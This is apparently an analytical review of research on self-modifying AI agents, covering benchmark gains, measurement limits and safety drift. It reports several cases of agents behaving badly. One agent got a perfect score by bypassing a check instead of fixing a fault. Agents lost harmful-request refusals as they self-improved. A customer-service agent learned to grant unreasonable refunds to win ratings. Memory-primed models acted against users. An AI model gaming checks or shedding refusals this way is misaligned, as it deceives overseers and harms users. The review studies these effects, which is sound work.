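The rest seems to be a real gain in coding ability. The agent that developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. When the researchers replaced its language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of SWE-bench problems, compared with 19 percent for the original agent using the same model. The agent that developed on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5 percent and the original agent scored 20. In a separate experiment on a different fault, one version earned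 a perfect score by getting around the check instead of fixing the fault.

### Measuring the ability to improve

Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, because editing an agent is a coding task. One comparison supports this: when the original agent did all the editing, scores rose at first but the gains soon tapered off. The assumption would be much less plausible for an agent designed to write poetry.

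In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore divided the agent into a part that does the task and a part that edits the agent, and let the editing part rewrite both. The new system improved about as much at coding as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. It also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, with a median accuracy of 71 percent. This score measures agreement with past decisions, so a higher score doesn't mean the agent writes better reviews.

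The system sometimes overcorrected, much as Pythia did with its clinical notes. According to the system's own notes, one version accepted 53 percent of papers and was right 61 percent of the time. A slightly later version accepted 94 percent and was right only 52 percent of the time.

To directly measure the ability to improve, the researchers froze editing parts that had developed on earlier tasks. They then gave each one 50 tries at building an agent for a new task, which was to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The table gives the median gain in accuracy over five runs.

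| What the system kept from earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 points |
| only the part that does the task | 10 points |
| only the part that edits the agent | 62 points |
| both parts | 63 points |

This is unusually direct evidence of recursive self-improvement in Yampolskiy's sense, because the later editing parts were better at producing good successors, even for an unfamiliar task. But the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so an editing part could make a large gain just by fixing the format. When the system started from a working, human-designed grader, 200 rounds raised its accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56.1 to 60.1 percent.

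The inherited editing part also seems to have saved time more than it raised the final level. When the system could keep rewriting its editing part for 200 rounds, it reached 64 percent with the inherited version and 61 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

Other successors choose parents differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, as *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes it, considers how well an agent's descendants perform, which is a practical way to score a program by what it leads to. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists reported results for several related systems. The Self-Improving Coding Agent went from 17 to 53 percent on part of SWE-bench Verified, and a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues reached 78.3 percent on 60 of the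 benchmark's problems. These systems used different language models and different problems, so the figures can't be used to rank their methods of self-modification.

### Safety lost along the way

A coding benchmark can't detect changes in behavior that it doesn't test. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined whether agents stay safe as they modify themselves to perform better.

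In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and summarized the strategies that had worked, with no change to its weights. The researchers then asked it to write harmful software, with and without those summaries in its instructions. In another experiment, a program rearranged the steps an agent used for coding tasks and kept the arrangement that scored highest. In that arrangement, the agent wrote three answers and selected one. The selection step tended to favor detailed answers, including harmful ones.

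| Self-modification | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered strategies | refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Remembered strategies | complied successfully | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Rearranged steps | refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Rearranged steps | complied successfully | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

As a fix, the first agent was instructed to treat its memories as references, not rules, and the second to consider safety when selecting an answer. Both instructions helped, but neither restored the original behavior.

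Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. In models trained on coding problems they had invented themselves, it fell steadily over 200 training steps, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, and tests at round 50 would have given no warning of the change that followed. The agent then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings.

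Some of the other results are weaker evidence about self-modification. For example, agents usually failed to notice malicious code hidden in software they found online, but an agent that never changed might have missed it too. In another test, leading models with a memory of past successes acted against the interests of users or companies in more than 60 percent of cases, and never did so without the memory. The researchers wrote those memories themselves, so the test shows that such memories can cause harm, but not how often agents would form them.

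The agents that lost refusals are still clear examples of change that is good by one standard and bad by another. The process kept their changes because those changes helped with coding, but the developers of the underlying models would count the lost refusals as damage.

### Why gains shrink

If a score has a maximum, its gains must eventually shrink. A system that starts at 40 out of 100 can gain a point or more in at most 60 rounds, however good it becomes at modifying itself. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) build on this arithmetic to argue more generally that gains from repeated revision level off if the set of changes a system can reach stays fixed. Steady gains require that set to keep growing, although growth alone doesn't guarantee them.

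They suggest that the set can grow even if the language model is frozen. For example, an agent might write a tool for running tests in isolation and later use it to check repairs it could not check before. The model would still eventually limit the system, but improvement might be uneven until then. They therefore recommend that safety auditors track changes to the scaffolding as well as to the model.

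"Reachable" has to mean reachable with the system's current tools. If it included what the system could reach with tools it acquires later, anything the system ever reaches would have been reachable from the start. The reachable set could then never grow, and the condition for steady gains could never be met.

The evidence for the argument is only suggestive. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave coding agents four rounds to fix each of 55 problems. For the stronger of two models, the average gain per round fell from 16 percentage points to 7 and then to 3. But the agents stopped working on a problem once they solved it, so the remaining problems were harder. The researchers also examined 401 sessions of real AI-assisted programming. The amount of code changed tended to fall from one saved version to the next, but it fell in a similar way in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools.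 The slowdown may therefore just be how people and machines revise a draft, with large changes first and polishing afterwards. The researchers have proposed, but not run, a decisive experiment that would keep the model fixed and vary only the scaffolding.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoBench*, found a similar pattern when they let leading models change both parts of an agent. Each model had 24 hours to improve a small agent by training the agent's language model, rewriting its scaffolding, or both. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the starting agent and a reference agent with a fully trained model. In runs that improved the agent, the first version submitted for evaluation typically produced about three-quarters of the total gain. In the longest run, which tried 16 versions, only two of the later ones set a new best score, and both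 came after the scaffolding was revised and the language model was retrained to match.

This result is less discouraging for recursive self-improvement than it may look, because the small agent did not do the research. GPT-6 Astra did, and it was no better at research at the end of the day than at the beginning. The experiment therefore tests whether a fixed researcher can keep improving something else, not whether improvements to the researcher would build on one another.

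Experiments by Xiao and colleagues also show why "better" can be hard to apply to part of a system. Whether a new scaffolding was an improvement depended on the model inside it. When they moved language models trained with one scaffolding to the reference scaffolding, the models' average score fell from 19.8 to 2.6 percent. The same move raised a standard model's score from 30.2 to 37.8 percent.

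### Fast progress by several measures

AI research as a whole shows no sign of leveling off. Leading companies now use their models to help develop the next ones, so each company is a self-modifying system in the broad sense that includes people. Progress is fast by the main measures of what these models can do.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon". Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define this as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes 50 percent of the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and models have advanced rapidly since then.

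By definition, a model still fails about half the tasks that are as long as its time horizon. The measure also doesn't cover the model's other behavior while working out an answer, such as exceeding its permissions.

Long horizons are also expensive to measure. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so rapid progress has made longer tasks necessary. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

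OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how AI is speeding up its own research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, often several at once, to write code and run experiments, and every category of research activity has increased since the start of the year. The company says it has met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But more activity doesn't show whether the extra work was worth doing, and people still define the system's tasks.

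Two broader cautions apply to such measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies have focused their training. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks are fairly good at ranking models but can't establish how much better one is than another. This difference between order and distance also affects claims about an intelligence explosion.

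In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model AI's contribution to research as a feedback loop to assess whether it will sustain the acceleration. If a 10 percent gain in AI's abilities speeds up research enough to add another 5 percent, which then adds 2.5 percent, the extra gains die out. If each gain produces a larger one, the gains grow. Their rough calculation from September 2026 suggests that such loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but are getting stronger.

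### When a measure wears out

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used for the Darwin Gödel Machine's best-known result, is no longer a good guide to progress. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's decision in February to stop relying on it. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A self-modifying system that used this benchmark to choose which successors to keep could therefore discard a better one, or keep one that had merely memorized answers.

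Errors of this kind are easy to make. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues built a scoring program for a related benchmark, it marked the known correct solutions to 23 of 50 problems as wrong. They found the mistake only because they could test the program on known solutions, which don't exist for unsolved problems.

A set of tasks also stops being a good measure once a system has trained on it. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, one of the weaker models, Qwen3.8-max, often chose its final agent by scores on the tasks that had supplied the training data, so a higher score could reflect memorization rather than real improvement. GPT-6 Astra retested its finalists on a full set of separate tasks, and in one case the results overturned a ranking based on fewer of those tasks.

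Even a good measurement helps only if the system acts on it. On one set of computer terminal tasks, tests showed that training had not helped Qwen's agent, but Qwen generated more data and trained it again. Astra abandoned training after a single comparison showed that training had lowered the score. The two agents finished with nearly the same result, so Qwen's extra training brought no benefit.

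### How much depends on the people who choose

People chose the benchmarks in all these experiments, so a rising score doesn't establish that self-modification tends in any particular direction by itself. One comparison in *Hyperagents* comes close to testing this by removing the archive and letting every new agent replace its parent, regardless of its score. The median accuracy at predicting which papers conferences had accepted stayed at zero, compared with 71 percent for the full system. Some of the five runs did make progress, and a stronger language model might make good changes more reliably. But for this system, most of the improvement depended on the ability to return to earlier versions and favor those that scored well.

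These experiments refute the strongest form of the objection, that repeated self-modification can only end in useless or simpler systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains extended to models and problems that were not used to choose its successors. The results fit well with the weaker claim that the direction comes from whoever sets the standard.

Some designers now let the system do part of the judging. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that evolves its evaluators along with its agents. A new evaluator takes over only if it passes a check against known correct answers, which the evaluators can't influence. The system can thus revise how it judges most changes, but people still supply the final check. A fixed evaluator isn't automatically safe either. Gong and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the evaluator can distort every round of selection.

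AI developers also judge progress by standards that capability scores don't measure. When OpenAI published its account of how AI speeds up its research, its chief scientist published a warning about the new dangers of that acceleration. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The same acceleration can therefore count as both research progress and a growing danger, even within one company.
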